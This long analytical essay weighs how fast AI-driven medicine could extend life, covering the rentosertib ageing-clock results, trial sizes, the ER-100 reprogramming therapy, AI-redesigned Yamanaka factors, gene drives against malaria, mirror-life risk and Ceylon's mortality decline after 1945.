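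The timing is also odd, because the readings fell most by week four and then levelled off or partly rose again while patients were still taking the drug. If the drug were slowing ageing, one would expect the benefit to persist or grow. The researchers point out that most of the individual protein changes lasted to week 12, so the clocks may track a drug's effects poorly. If so, that is also a reason to trust the week-four readings less.

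Patients on 60 mg once a day had the best lung results, but the two clocks trained on mortality showed no significant change in that group, according to TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026). The most consistent clock readings came from patients taking 30 mg twice a day. The researchers suggested that smaller, more frequent doses might keep the drug at a steadier level in the blood, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

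The clocks could still detect a three-year improvement even though their estimates of these patients' ages were typically off by 5.4 to 16.2 years before treatment. If a clock's error for a patient stays the same, it doesn't affect the measured change, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy can still show a two-kilo loss.

Even a perfectly measured fall in biological age would be a surrogate marker, so it wouldn't show that the drug extends life, just as a steadier heartbeat didn't show that heart drugs did in the 1980s. One reviewer fairly pointed out that a marker can be useful without measuring a cause of ageing, as long as it reliably predicts outcomes that matter. Twelve weeks was far too short to find out whether the clock readings predict those outcomes.

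In an interview with Negrin Ochoa (2026), *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, Zhavoronkov called the idea that AI has brought doubled lifespans close "absolute nonsense". He said it would take a decade to prove that rentosertib works against ageing, and then only if regulators approve it. He also said that no drug in 150 years had been clinically proven to extend life. HIV drugs and many others have lengthened patients' lives in trials, so this is wrong as stated, but it holds if he meant drugs that extend life in healthy people.

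Zhavoronkov's caution is somewhat more credible because he has a financial interest in optimism. His fellow chief executive, Feng Ren, sounded more hopeful the day after the results came out, telling an audience in Macau, "We might have a chance to stop biological aging" (Vincent, 2026, *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'*). Insilico's shares had risen 11% since the announcement.

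### How many people a proof would take

An example shows why Zhavoronkov's decade is reasonable. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate among 70-year-olds by 20%. The risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age, so the drug has roughly the same effect as making people a little over two years younger. That is less than some of the clock readings implied.

The main thing researchers need is deaths. If they split volunteers evenly between drug and placebo and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of deaths required is

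$$D=\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.8)^2}\approx 630.$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and 0.8 is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. The number of participants needed depends on how long the researchers will wait for those 630 deaths. The table assumes that 2% of untreated people die in the first year and that this risk rises by 10% a year.

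| Length of follow-up | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 35,000 |
| 2 years | about 17,000 |
| 5 years | about 6,000 |
| 10 years | about 2,500 |

In the five-year version, about 350 of the 3,000 people on placebo would die, compared with about 280 of the 3,000 on the drug. Recruiting them would take another two years, and with time to plan the trial and analyse the results, the total would be close to Zhavoronkov's ten years. The trial would probably need more people than this, because volunteers tend to be healthier than average. If their death rate were half as high, the researchers would need about twice as many of them.

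The largest COVID vaccine trials had about 35,000 participants, so a determined government could in principle run a trial of that size and have an answer after one year of follow-up, but only if the drug starts to prevent deaths at once. If the benefit takes three years to appear, a one-year trial will miss it, however many people join.

A stronger drug that really made people six years younger would cut their death rate by about 44%. Around 100 deaths would then be enough to detect the effect, and researchers could record that many among 3,000 people in two years. This is the strongest support for Amodei's view that better drugs would make trials quicker, but researchers would first have to find such a drug.

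### ER-100 and the resetting of cells

Some biologists think a much larger effect will require resetting cells directly. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed human tests of ER-100, which Contrary Research's *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (2026) describes as the first cell reprogramming treatment to get that far. The Boston company Life Biosciences developed it for glaucoma, in which the nerve from the eye to the brain slowly deteriorates, and for a condition in which the same nerve suddenly loses its blood supply. Doctors first injected it into the eye of a glaucoma patient later that year.

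The idea behind ER-100 starts from the fact that a skin cell and a nerve cell in the same person carry essentially the same genes but differ in which ones are active. Chemical tags on the DNA, and on the proteins it wraps around, help control this. The pattern of tags shifts with age. Some scientists think the shift is a major cause of ageing, while others suspect it is largely a consequence.

In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found that four proteins could turn an adult mouse cell into something very like an embryonic stem cell, which can develop into any tissue. These proteins, known as the Yamanaka factors, attach to DNA and change which genes are active. Over two or three weeks, they shut down the genes that make a cell a skin cell and switch on those typical of an embryo. Most of the tags associated with age disappear along the way. In partial reprogramming, scientists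 stop the process early, hoping to remove signs of age while the cell is still a skin cell or a nerve cell.

Reprogramming cells too far would be disastrous in a living body, because a heart made of stem cells couldn't pump blood. In some mouse experiments, switching on all four factors throughout the body caused teratomas, tumours that contain a jumble of tissues. In others, the mice died within days as their livers and intestines failed. Stopping early doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2014, a Japanese team halted the process partway in mice and found kidney tumours that resembled a childhood cancer.

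ER-100's designers tried to reduce these risks in two ways. They used only OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, leaving out MYC, which can itself cause cancer. They also designed the three genes, which a modified virus carries into cells at the back of the eye, to be active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. Doctors can stop the antibiotic if something goes wrong, but this would not undo harm already done.

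The eye was a sensible place to start. It is small and fairly closed off, so a low dose reaches the right cells and little of the virus spreads to the rest of the body. Doctors can look directly at the retina, measure sight precisely, and treat only one eye. The nerve cells that glaucoma destroys do not divide, which probably lowers the risk of tumours. The body also cannot replace these cells, so patients have few alternatives. Animal evidence was encouraging too. In 2020, Yuancheng Lu, David Sinclair and colleagues reported that the three factors had regrown damaged nerve fibres in mice and restored part of the sight lost in a condition like glaucoma. Sinclair co-founded Life Biosciences.

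The trial is a Phase 1 study, so it mainly checks for harm, including inflammation and immune reactions, though doctors will also test patients' vision. The best outcome would be evidence that they can partly reprogram cells in a human eye without serious damage, and perhaps that some sight returns. That would be remarkable, but it would tell us nothing about lifespan and very little about treating a whole body. Whole-body treatment would require the virus to reach billions of cells in many organs, and each type of cell might need the factors for a different length of time. With so many cells, even a tiny chance of each one turning cancerous could be unacceptable.

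Reprogramming changes the chemical tags on DNA but not the sequence. It would therefore leave in place the mutations that limit lifespan in Efimov and colleagues' model.

### Redesigning the factors with AI

The factors in ER-100 came from laboratory work in 2006, long before AI could design proteins. In August 2025, OpenAI and the California start-up Retro Biosciences reported that AI could improve the factors. They used GPT-4b micro, a small language model trained largely on protein data, to suggest new versions of SOX2 and KLF4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested $180 million in Retro.

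The natural factors typically convert fewer than one cell in a thousand, and the process can take three weeks. When Retro's scientists tested the model's versions of SOX2 in human skin cells, more than 30% were better than the natural protein at switching on genes typical of stem cells, compared with fewer than 10% of candidates in an ordinary screen. The successful versions had, on average, more than 100 of the protein's 317 building blocks changed. For KLF4, almost half of the model's suggestions were improvements.

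The best combinations raised the activity of stem-cell marker genes to more than 50 times the level that the natural factors achieved. More than 30% of cells from donors over 50 began to show such markers within seven days. The treated cells also had fewer signs of DNA damage than cells given the natural factors.

The "50 times" figure measures how strongly the cells were turning into stem cells, not how much they were rejuvenated. Stem cells are useful for growing replacement tissue in a dish, but with a treatment like ER-100, doctors are trying to avoid something close to this outcome, and a factor that works faster may leave them less time to stop. The reduced DNA damage is more relevant to ageing. However, all these results came from cells in the laboratory, and neither company had shown that the new proteins were safe or useful in animals or people.

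Still, the experiment is good evidence for part of Amodei's argument. A protein of 317 amino acids has more possible variants than anyone could test, and the model found good ones far from the natural sequence in a few attempts. The laboratory could check each attempt within days or weeks.

### The years AI saved, and the years it didn't

If rentosertib's early stage would otherwise have taken 2.5 to 4 years, finishing it in 18 months saved between 1 and 2.5 years. On Insilico's schedule, that shortens the whole path to approval from about 12 or 13 years to a little under 11. Even if AI had found the target and designed the molecule instantly, the remaining steps would still have taken more than nine years.

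AI hasn't clearly made the later steps more likely to succeed either. AJMC cites earlier research in which AI-discovered drugs failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs. A faster start is worth much less if most candidates still fail several years later.

But treating patients accounts for little of the delay. The planned treatment in the Phase 2a and Phase 3 trials adds up to 64 weeks. According to AJMC, Insilico finished its first human tests 30 months after it began looking for a target, which leaves about eight years until the hoped-for approval. Much of that time goes on finding patients, getting permission, analysing results and preparing the next trial. Better organisation, with or without AI, could shorten all of these. A trial of whether a drug slows ageing is different, because researchers would spend most of the time waiting to see which participants die.

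The queue for human testing may get longer. By July 2026, Insilico had produced 31 drug candidates, of which 13 had permission for human trials and only rentosertib had reached Phase 3. If other companies' AI systems generate candidates at a similar pace, the companies will compete for the same hospitals and volunteers.

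## Gene drives and mirror bacteria: medical research that could alter ecosystems

A drug trial like rentosertib's puts only the volunteers at risk, but some other medical research could alter ecosystems. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests wiping out disease-carrying mosquitoes with gene drives. He favors this approach because it takes one or a few central actions, while a treatment campaign has to reach millions of people one by one. But a gene that spreads by itself through a wild population would be hard to stop if something went wrong.

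Malaria is the main target of gene drive research. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the disease killed 634,000 people in 2025, about 6,000 more than the year before (Santhosh, 2026, *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*). Africa bears 95% of the burden, and roughly three-quarters of those who die there are children under five, according to Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos*. Mosquitoes increasingly survive the insecticides used in home spraying and on bed nets, and the parasites are becoming less sensitive to the main drugs.

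### How a drive spreads

Mosquitoes, like people, have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and pass one of them at random to each offspring. A mosquito with one copy of a new gene therefore passes it to about half of its offspring. If the gene harms its carriers, natural selection usually removes it.

A gene drive changes those odds because it includes CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen spot. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the ordinary copy of the gene, and the cell repairs the break using the copy with the drive as a template. Both copies then contain the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

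Suppose a drive always copied itself and did its carriers no harm. An ordinary copy of the gene would then survive only in offspring that inherited ordinary copies from both parents. If a share $w$ of copies is ordinary now, the share one generation later is $w^2$. A drive that starts at 12.5% of copies would rise to 23%, 41%, 66%, 88% and 99% over the next five generations. A harmless gene that did not copy itself would stay at about 12.5%.

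*A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes a drive that disrupts a gene female *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes need for normal sexual development. The species is one of Africa's main malaria carriers. Females with two disrupted copies can't bite or lay eggs, but males stay fertile and so do most females with one copy. While the drive is rare, nearly every carrier has only one copy, so most carriers can breed and spread the drive even though it can eventually suppress the population.

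Males passed the drive to 96% of their offspring and females to 99%. The researchers introduced it into two cages of 600 mosquitoes each, where it started in 12.5% of the copies of the target gene. One population stopped producing eggs in the eighth generation and the other in the twelfth. The populations collapsed more slowly than in the idealised calculation, partly because females with one copy of the drive had about half the usual number of young.

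Small cages are an easy test, since mosquitoes hardly have to search for food or mates. In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in cages of almost five cubic metres, with insects of different ages and an artificial sunset to encourage swarming. All four populations that received the drive died out within 245 to 311 days, while two without it survived. Egg numbers fell clearly only after the drive had reached more than 90% of gene copies, so counting mosquitoes after a wild release would give little warning of a collapse.

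The main technical obstacle is resistance. An earlier drive against a different fertility gene failed because mutations soon appeared that stopped CRISPR from cutting the gene but left it working. Neither team found such a mutation in the new target, where very few changes seem to leave the gene working. But a mutation that arises once in ten million mosquitoes would probably never appear in a few cages, and it could arise many times in a country. Kyrou and colleagues say they can't call the drive resistance-proof. If resistance did spread, the mosquito population would probably recover, so the likely result would be a failed malaria programme rather than a damaged ecosystem.

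Other researchers want to keep the mosquitoes but make them harmless. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes mosquitoes that were engineered in a contained laboratory and strongly inhibited malaria parasites from infected children. The mosquitoes carry only part of a gene drive, so they can't drive the gene through a population without a second strain that supplies the rest.

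### If the mosquito disappeared

Many animals eat *Anopheles gambiae*, but few if any seem to depend on it. In wetlands in western Kenya, 54% of 330 potential predators had eaten its young, according to *Larval mosquito management and risk to aquatic ecosystems*. *Effects of the removal or reduction in density of the malaria mosquito* (Collins, Bonds and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the research and found no evidence that any species eats only *Anopheles* mosquitoes. The closest to a specialist is a jumping spider around Lake Victoria that prefers mosquitoes full of blood but readily eats other kinds.

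This is reassuring, though much of that review came from Imperial College London, which also leads Target Malaria, the best-known consortium developing gene drives. Some scientists in affected countries are more worried. In *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix*, Githuku quotes Opakrwoth Caysie, an environmental scientist there, who points out that mosquito larvae recycle nutrients in water and warns of effects throughout the food web. Caysie was talking about suppressing all of *Anopheles*, a group of hundreds of species, most of which don't carry malaria. Today's drives aim at far fewer species, but the DNA sequence that Kyrou and colleagues targeted is almost the same in several closely related species, and interbreeding could carry the drive into some of them.

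Another mosquito might take over the habitat. *Release of genetically engineered insects* names *Anopheles arabiensis*, which competes with *Anopheles gambiae* and also carries malaria, and cites evidence that it has already replaced *Anopheles gambiae* in some towns. The ecosystem might then be fine, but people would keep dying of malaria. *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* considers a longer chain, in which a decline in *Anopheles gambiae* reduces the number of predators, and this allows some other disease-carrying insect to increase. This could happen only if a predator relied heavily on *Anopheles gambiae*, which is why the findings on diet matter so much.

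Gene-drive mosquitoes would be difficult to recall after release. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* reports a partial remedy, a second engineered mosquito with a protein that blocks CRISPR, which held back the drive in cage experiments. In the wild, people would have to notice the problem early and release the second mosquito wherever the first had spread, possibly in several countries. Even if this worked, it would leave engineered genes in the population and wouldn't bring back mosquitoes that had already died out.

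### Small steps and one large one

Researchers plan to work up to a release of gene-drive mosquitoes in stages. *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* describes the WHO's testing pathway, which starts in indoor insectaries and large cages, then moves to small field trials, and then to larger releases with long-term monitoring. Target Malaria added early steps using insects without a drive. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* describes the 2019 release of sterile males in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso. The next step was fertile males that father almost only sons, also without a drive.

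Each of these steps is a little riskier than the one before, but the first release of a working drive would increase the risk much more. Doctors can start with a low dose of a drug, but there is no equivalent for a drive designed to spread from a handful of insects, so a small trial might stay small only if the sea or a desert surrounds it. This is one reason for studying islands. According to Gene Drive Network's *Gene drive approaches for public health* (2026), a University of California group has surveyed mosquitoes in the island nation of São Tomé and Príncipe to prepare for possible trials. A laboratory at the University of York is instead working on drives that fade out with time or distance, and hopes to have a prototype ready for possible field tests within ten years.

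In Burkina Faso the plan failed long before the large step. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that on 11 August 2025 Target Malaria released about 16,000 of the males that father mostly sons. Target Malaria says that the national biosafety and environmental agencies had approved the release in July, and that an ethics committee and the local villages had agreed to it. A week after the release, the authorities ordered the team to suspend all work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project. GeneConvene's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* adds that the authorities sealed the laboratories, ordered the destruction of all samples and had the released males killed with insecticide.

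False rumours that the mosquitoes spread disease or sterilised people had helped turn opinion against the project. Githuku also reports stronger objections. In close-knit villages, leaders often decide for everyone, and some campaigners doubt that anyone can explain the technology well enough for villagers to give meaningful consent. Critics of the 2019 release had called it "medical colonialism".

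The ecological risk from these insects was slight, because a trait that reduces its carriers' chances of surviving or reproducing should die out without a gene drive to spread it. The consortium had worked in the country since 2012 and had every permit it needed, but it didn't have enough political support for the project to last two weeks.

By June 2026, Gene Drive Network listed the institutes in Burkina Faso, Ghana and Mali as former partners of Target Malaria. Work continued in closed laboratories in Uganda, though Think Global Health said there were no plans for a release there. Equatorial Guinea was considering gene drives with the University of California group. Nobody had yet released a gene drive into the environment, and Gene Drive Network, which favours the research, expected no proposal for a field trial for at least another five years.

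### The cost of waiting

Supporters of gene drives reply that people will also die if the technology is delayed. Think Global Health complains that campaigners often describe the technology's risks vividly but not the risks of doing nothing. At the 2025 rate, malaria would kill about 3.2 million people in five years. A drive against one mosquito species wouldn't prevent all of those deaths, but if it could prevent even a fifth, each year of delay would mean about 127,000 more deaths.

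But governments can fight malaria in other ways while they wait for gene drives. Burkina Faso, which did not use them, reported 44% fewer malaria deaths in 2025 than in 2024, down from around 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Changes in reporting could explain some of the fall, and reported deaths are only part of the toll (the WHO estimated over 16,000 in the country in 2023). There is also room to spend more. Santhosh reports that malaria funding in 2025 met 38% of the need and that many countries were vaccinating fewer people than planned, largely for lack of money.

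The harm caused by delay is a strong reason to finish the cage work and prepare trials quickly, but a much weaker reason to skip stages. If an almost harmless release could end a thirteen-year programme in one country, a release that went wrong might end such research across the continent.

### From mirror-image drugs to mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Living things mostly use only one form of each molecule. For example, DNA contains right-handed sugars, and living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

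Handedness matters in medicine because molecules in the body have to fit together. Esomeprazole, a left-handed acid reflux drug, works slightly better than omeprazole, which is a mixture of both hands. A more ambitious approach is to make mirror-image protein drugs. The body's enzymes break down many protein drugs quickly but have trouble binding to mirror-image proteins, which could therefore last longer and might also provoke a weaker immune response. These drugs need ordinary safety tests, but they can't reproduce, and doctors can stop giving one if it causes harm.

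No mirror bacterium exists, but one could reproduce if it were made. In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one. Adamala had previously worked towards making a mirror cell.

The scientists worried that the misfit that makes mirror drugs attractive would also protect a mirror microbe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off an infection. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. With few natural enemies, it could spread through soil and water as well as living bodies. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong evidence emerged that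 they would not be exceptionally dangerous. They also asked funders not to support work aimed at creating them, but didn't propose stopping research on mirror-image drugs.

Some experts think the alarm is premature. One whom Cara interviewed took the threat "not at all" seriously, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason to think there is time, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the organism would be. The 2024 group also thought mirror life was at least a decade away. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that powerful AI could find a way to make it much sooner and help someone do so.

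Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, raised a better objection when he told Cara that nobody knows whether such an organism would be viable, competitive or stable outside carefully controlled conditions. It might starve, for example, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The 2024 group answered that some nutrients have no handedness and could be enough. Settling this by experiment would require making the organism.

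Scientists disagree less about creating mirror organisms than about the research that might lead to them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute as saying that "pretty much everyone" opposes creating them. But some of the chemistry that would help drug researchers could also bring a mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of an organism that is still far off shouldn't halt useful work on molecules.

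So far, policy on mirror life has consisted of recommendations. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risk, and that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also drawn attention to the danger. In the summer of 2026, scientists were still pressing for a ban, and Ireland wrote that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might think.

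### When slowing down is not enough

A gene drive or a mirror bacterium could keep spreading after everyone had stopped releasing it, so slow spread would help only if people could use the extra time to reverse the damage. For a fish stock, by contrast, the rate of change may be all that matters, because boats that take too much one year can take less the next, and the stock will grow back unless it has collapsed.

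Health services can give a new vaccine to millions of people within months and still stop if reports of harm come in. Stopping doesn't help those already injured, but it protects everyone else. In this important respect, a rapid vaccination campaign is safer than the slow release of something that can't be stopped.

Gene drives and mirror bacteria also differ in how much researchers can learn before they commit themselves. They can learn a great deal about gene drives from cages, sterile males and incomplete drives, although the first open release would still be a gamble. Safe tests for mirror bacteria are limited to things like how immune cells react to individual molecules. Testing whether the whole organism could survive in soil or infect an animal would require creating the potentially dangerous organism itself. This is a good reason to continue staged work on gene drives but not build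 mirror bacteria at all.

Most medicines pose neither problem, so a large increase in new drugs needn't bring a similar increase in danger to wild species. Better drugs could make the riskier options less necessary. A vaccine that reliably prevented malaria would protect the same children as a gene drive, and a health ministry could withdraw it.

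## The sudden fall in death rates after 1945

Medicine has already cut death rates very quickly once. In the 1940s and 1950s, the insecticide DDT, antibiotics such as penicillin, and several new vaccines reached poor countries within a few years of each other, and governments there could use them without doing any of the research. *Disease and Development* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2007) covers 47 countries. In the poorest group, average life expectancy rose from 41 years in 1940 to 62 in 1980. That is much slower than the doubling Amodei predicted, but it is the closest thing to a historical test of what happens when many cures arrive together.

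Researchers have argued most about Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where the death rate fell by 30% in a single year.

### How much did DDT do?

DDT kills mosquitoes that land on a sprayed wall, and it keeps working for more than six months, so teams need to spray each house only twice a year, according to *Global Fight against Malaria*. Ceylon tried it in one area in November 1945 and had extended the spraying nationwide by 1947 (*Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*). The death rate on the island, which had about 6.7 million people, fell from 20.3 per thousand in 1946 to 14.3 in 1947 and 10.9 in 1953.

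Deaths in Ceylon fell sharply before DDT spraying was widespread, as Frederiksen pointed out in *Malaria Control and Population Pressure in Ceylon* (1960), although some observers had credited DDT with almost all of the sudden drop. In the second half of 1946, spraying protected only 18% of the population, but deaths were already 25% lower than a year earlier. They had fallen by 24% in districts with little malaria and no spraying, and by 26% in the malarial districts. His figures for a longer period suggest a larger effect from DDT. Between late 1944 and late 1953, the death rate fell by 48% in the malarial districts and 41% in the others.

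Later researchers estimated how much of the fall was due to DDT. They checked whether death rates fell further in districts where more schoolchildren had enlarged spleens, a common sign of malaria. Peter Newman concluded that DDT explained 42% of the fall. R. H. Gray got 23% and Louis Molineaux 27%, largely because they measured the percentage fall in each district instead of the absolute fall. Malarial districts started with higher death rates, so even if rates fell by the same percentage everywhere, the absolute fall would be larger there.

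Langford (1996), in *Reasons for the decline in mortality in Sri Lanka*, thought all three had missed that 1946 was an unusually bad year to measure from. The death rate had already dropped to 17.9 in 1942, after the government opened many more clinics for mothers and babies and began paying for school meals, but it rose again during the war, when food ran short. Some of the fall in 1947 was therefore a return to normal. Langford guessed that DDT cut the average death rate for 1947 to 1951 by 16% at most, and admitted that the evidence couldn't settle the matter.

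That 16% is a cut in the death rate, while the other estimates are shares of the fall, so they are not directly comparable. It equals about 2.5 deaths per thousand people, or roughly a third of the drop since 1946. On any of these estimates, most of the improvement came from something other than DDT. Clinics, food, new drugs and insecticide all improved survival at about the same time, which makes Ceylon a better parallel for a broad medical advance than if one chemical had caused the whole fall.

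### Deaths fall first and births later

Ceylon's birth rate hardly changed at first. Gunasekera, in *The Economy of Sri Lanka 1948-73*, puts it at 39.7 per thousand in 1947 and still 30.0 in 1971, when the death rate had fallen to 7.6. The population grew from 6.7 million to 12.7 million in those 25 years.

Demographers call this pattern the demographic transition. In a poor country without modern medicine, birth and death rates are both high, so the population grows slowly. Better health then lowers the death rate, and the population grows quickly until the birth rate falls too. That happens years or decades later, as parents see that more of their children survive, girls stay in school longer and contraception becomes available.

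If $b$ is the birth rate, $d$ the death rate and nobody migrates, the population after $T$ years is

$$P(T)=P(0)\,\exp\left(\int_0^T \big(b(t)-d(t)\big)\,dt\right).$$

A population's growth depends on how far its birth rate exceeds its death rate, and for how long. Suppose an island starts with 6.7 million people and has 25 more births than deaths per thousand people each year, until births suddenly fall to match deaths.

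| Length of the gap | Final population | Multiple of the starting population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.6 million | 1.3 |
| 25 years | 12.4 million | 1.9 |
| 50 years | 23 million | 3.4 |
| 100 years | 79 million | 11.8 |

The 25-year row is close to what happened in Ceylon. Doubling the gap squares the multiple, so a country that takes a century to bring births down ends up with more than six times as many people as one that takes 25 years.

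In practice, birth rates fall gradually. According to the World Bank's *Sri Lankan Population Change and Demographic Bonus* (2012), fertility in Sri Lanka began to decline in the 1960s and reached replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, by 1994. The population kept growing after that, partly because the large generations born earlier were still having children. *Sri Lanka Population Growth Slows but Continues* (Farzan, 2025) reports that it grew by 0.5% a year between 2012 and 2024, when the census counted 21.8 million people. If the gap between birth and death rates had stayed at 25 per thousand since 1946, there would have been about 46 million. Most of the difference is due to falling fertility, and some is due to emigration.

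### The strain on Ceylon, and the case for waiting

The extra people were children at first, and the government had promised them free schooling, free health care and subsidised food. Gunasekera reports that under-15s rose from 37% of the population in 1946 to 42% in 1963. Spending on these services grew with the number of people entitled to them, and revenue did not keep up. The next problem was a shortage of jobs, as the number of people joining the labour force rose from about 54,000 a year between 1946 and 1953 to about 110,000 a year between 1963 and 1971. A survey in 1969–70 found that more than a third of workers aged 18 to 24 were unemployed.

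Population growth was only part of the trouble. Over the same period the prices of tea and rubber, the island's main exports, fell badly, and Gunasekera also blames the government for failing to develop other exports while times were good. A richer economy might have had jobs for the same number of young people. The government also had plenty of warning, since a baby born in 1947 would not look for a job until the 1960s.

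Some people had foreseen the strain and wanted to slow the spread of modern medicine. In *Public Health Practice and Population Pressure in the Tropics*, a lecture to other specialists in tropical medicine, Russell (1951) described their argument. They wanted poor, crowded countries to develop their farms, schools and economies first, and to hold back modern disease control until people wanted smaller families. One accused public health workers of "setting the stage for disaster". This was an early version of the argument about absorptive capacity, applied to DDT rather than AI.

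Russell replied that no country had made such a policy work, and that widespread disease would hold back the education and prosperity that lead people to have fewer children. He wanted health workers to continue while governments tried to lower birth rates. The critics were right that the population would grow very fast. But the fall in Ceylon's death rate between 1946 and 1948 meant about 50,000 fewer deaths a year. Delaying the health work until fertility began to fall in the 1960s could have led to several hundred thousand more deaths. The mass famine that some had predicted never came, although food shortages in 1974 raised the death rate, especially on the tea estates.

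### Did better health make countries poorer?

We can't tell from one country's history whether rapid medical progress generally helps or harms an economy, because too many other things changed at the same time. Comparing healthy countries with unhealthy ones isn't enough either, since a well-run country may be good at both medicine and business. Acemoglu and Johnson tried to avoid these problems by using inventions that arrived from abroad. For each country, they combined the death rates from 15 infectious diseases in about 1940 with the dates when an effective treatment or control measure for each disease became available worldwide. This method predicted a large fall in deaths for a country with a lot of malaria and tuberculosis, however well or badly its government ran the economy. They used the predicted fall to isolate the part of each country's gain in life expectancy that came from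 the new technology.

They estimated that each 1% increase in life expectancy led to 1.7 to 2% more people after 40 to 60 years. At that rate, a country whose life expectancy rose from 40 to 60 would end up with roughly twice the population it would otherwise have had. Births also increased, because girls who would have died grew up and had children.

Total output didn't rise detectably, so there was less for each person. In *Disease and Development Revisited* (2013), Bloom, Canning and Fink reran the calculation with the same data. Their version of the original estimate implies that a 10% gain in life expectancy left income per person about 13% lower in 2000 than it would have been. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the lower income to more people sharing the same machines and buildings until more could be built, and the same land, which a country can do little to expand.

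"Lower" here means lower than it would have been without the health gains. Typical income per person in the poorest group of countries still more than doubled between 1940 and 1980. Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that the health gains were a great benefit in themselves.

Bloom and colleagues dispute even the relative loss. Countries that were already healthy in 1940 had little room to improve, so they gained fewer years of life than countries with poor health. They also grew faster afterwards, perhaps because healthy children had become productive adults. Health gains would then seem to slow growth, when poor health at the start was to blame. Once Bloom and colleagues allowed for life expectancy in 1940, a simple comparison showed health gains going with faster growth. The predicted fall in deaths was also no longer useful, because it added almost no information to the 1940 figures.

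They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that better health raises income. It does show that the claim that better health lowers income depends on an assumption nobody can check with data from 47 countries, so the effect on income remains uncertain. The population estimate relies on the same method, but it has independent support. If deaths fall and births don't, the population must grow unless people leave, and records from places like Ceylon show that growth.

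### What fed the extra people

The world's population doubled from three billion in 1960 to six billion in 2000. Farmers fed the extra people mainly by growing more on each field. In the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, plant breeders produced short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice. Older varieties grew tall and fell over if farmers gave them much fertiliser, but the new ones could hold up a heavy head of grain. With fertiliser and irrigation, world cereal yields more than doubled between 1961 and 2000, while the area planted with cereals grew by only a few per cent.

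The new rice varieties arrived when they did partly by luck. The best known, IR8, came out in 1966, twenty years after Ceylon's death rate began its steep fall. The doctors and sanitary engineers of 1946 couldn't have counted on it. In the meantime, Ceylon relied heavily on imported food, which still made up almost half of its imports in the early 1970s.

The island also gained usable land. Frederiksen noted that 62% of its people lived on the fifth of the country that had little malaria, and expected malaria control to relieve the crowding by opening up the rest. Settlers did move into the dry zone, but much of it was forest. Tree cover fell from roughly 44% of the island in the mid-1950s to about 27% by the early 1980s, though logging and other development also contributed to the loss.

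Fertiliser caused a different kind of damage. Farmers worldwide used about seven times as much nitrogen fertiliser in 2000 as in 1961, and crops take up only around half of what farmers spread. Rain washes much of the rest into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, the bacteria that break them down use up the oxygen in the water, and fish suffocate or leave. This happens every summer in part of the Gulf of Mexico. Higher yields also saved a great deal of forest that farmers would otherwise have cleared, so nature might have fared even worse without them. But food supply kept up with population partly by using up other resources, and people now disagree about how much more of this the planet can take.

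### Malaria comes back

By 1963 Ceylon had only 17 recorded cases of malaria, 11 of them caught abroad. The authorities disbanded many of the spraying teams and relaxed their checks, according to *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka*. An epidemic of more than 500,000 cases followed in 1967 and 1968.

The teams went back to work, but *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* reports that DDT no longer worked well because so many mosquitoes had become resistant. Each round of spraying had killed the vulnerable insects and left the resistant ones to breed. More large epidemics followed, including one of 680,000 cases in 1987 (*Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*). Sri Lanka eliminated malaria in the 2010s, about half a century after it first came within a few cases of doing so.

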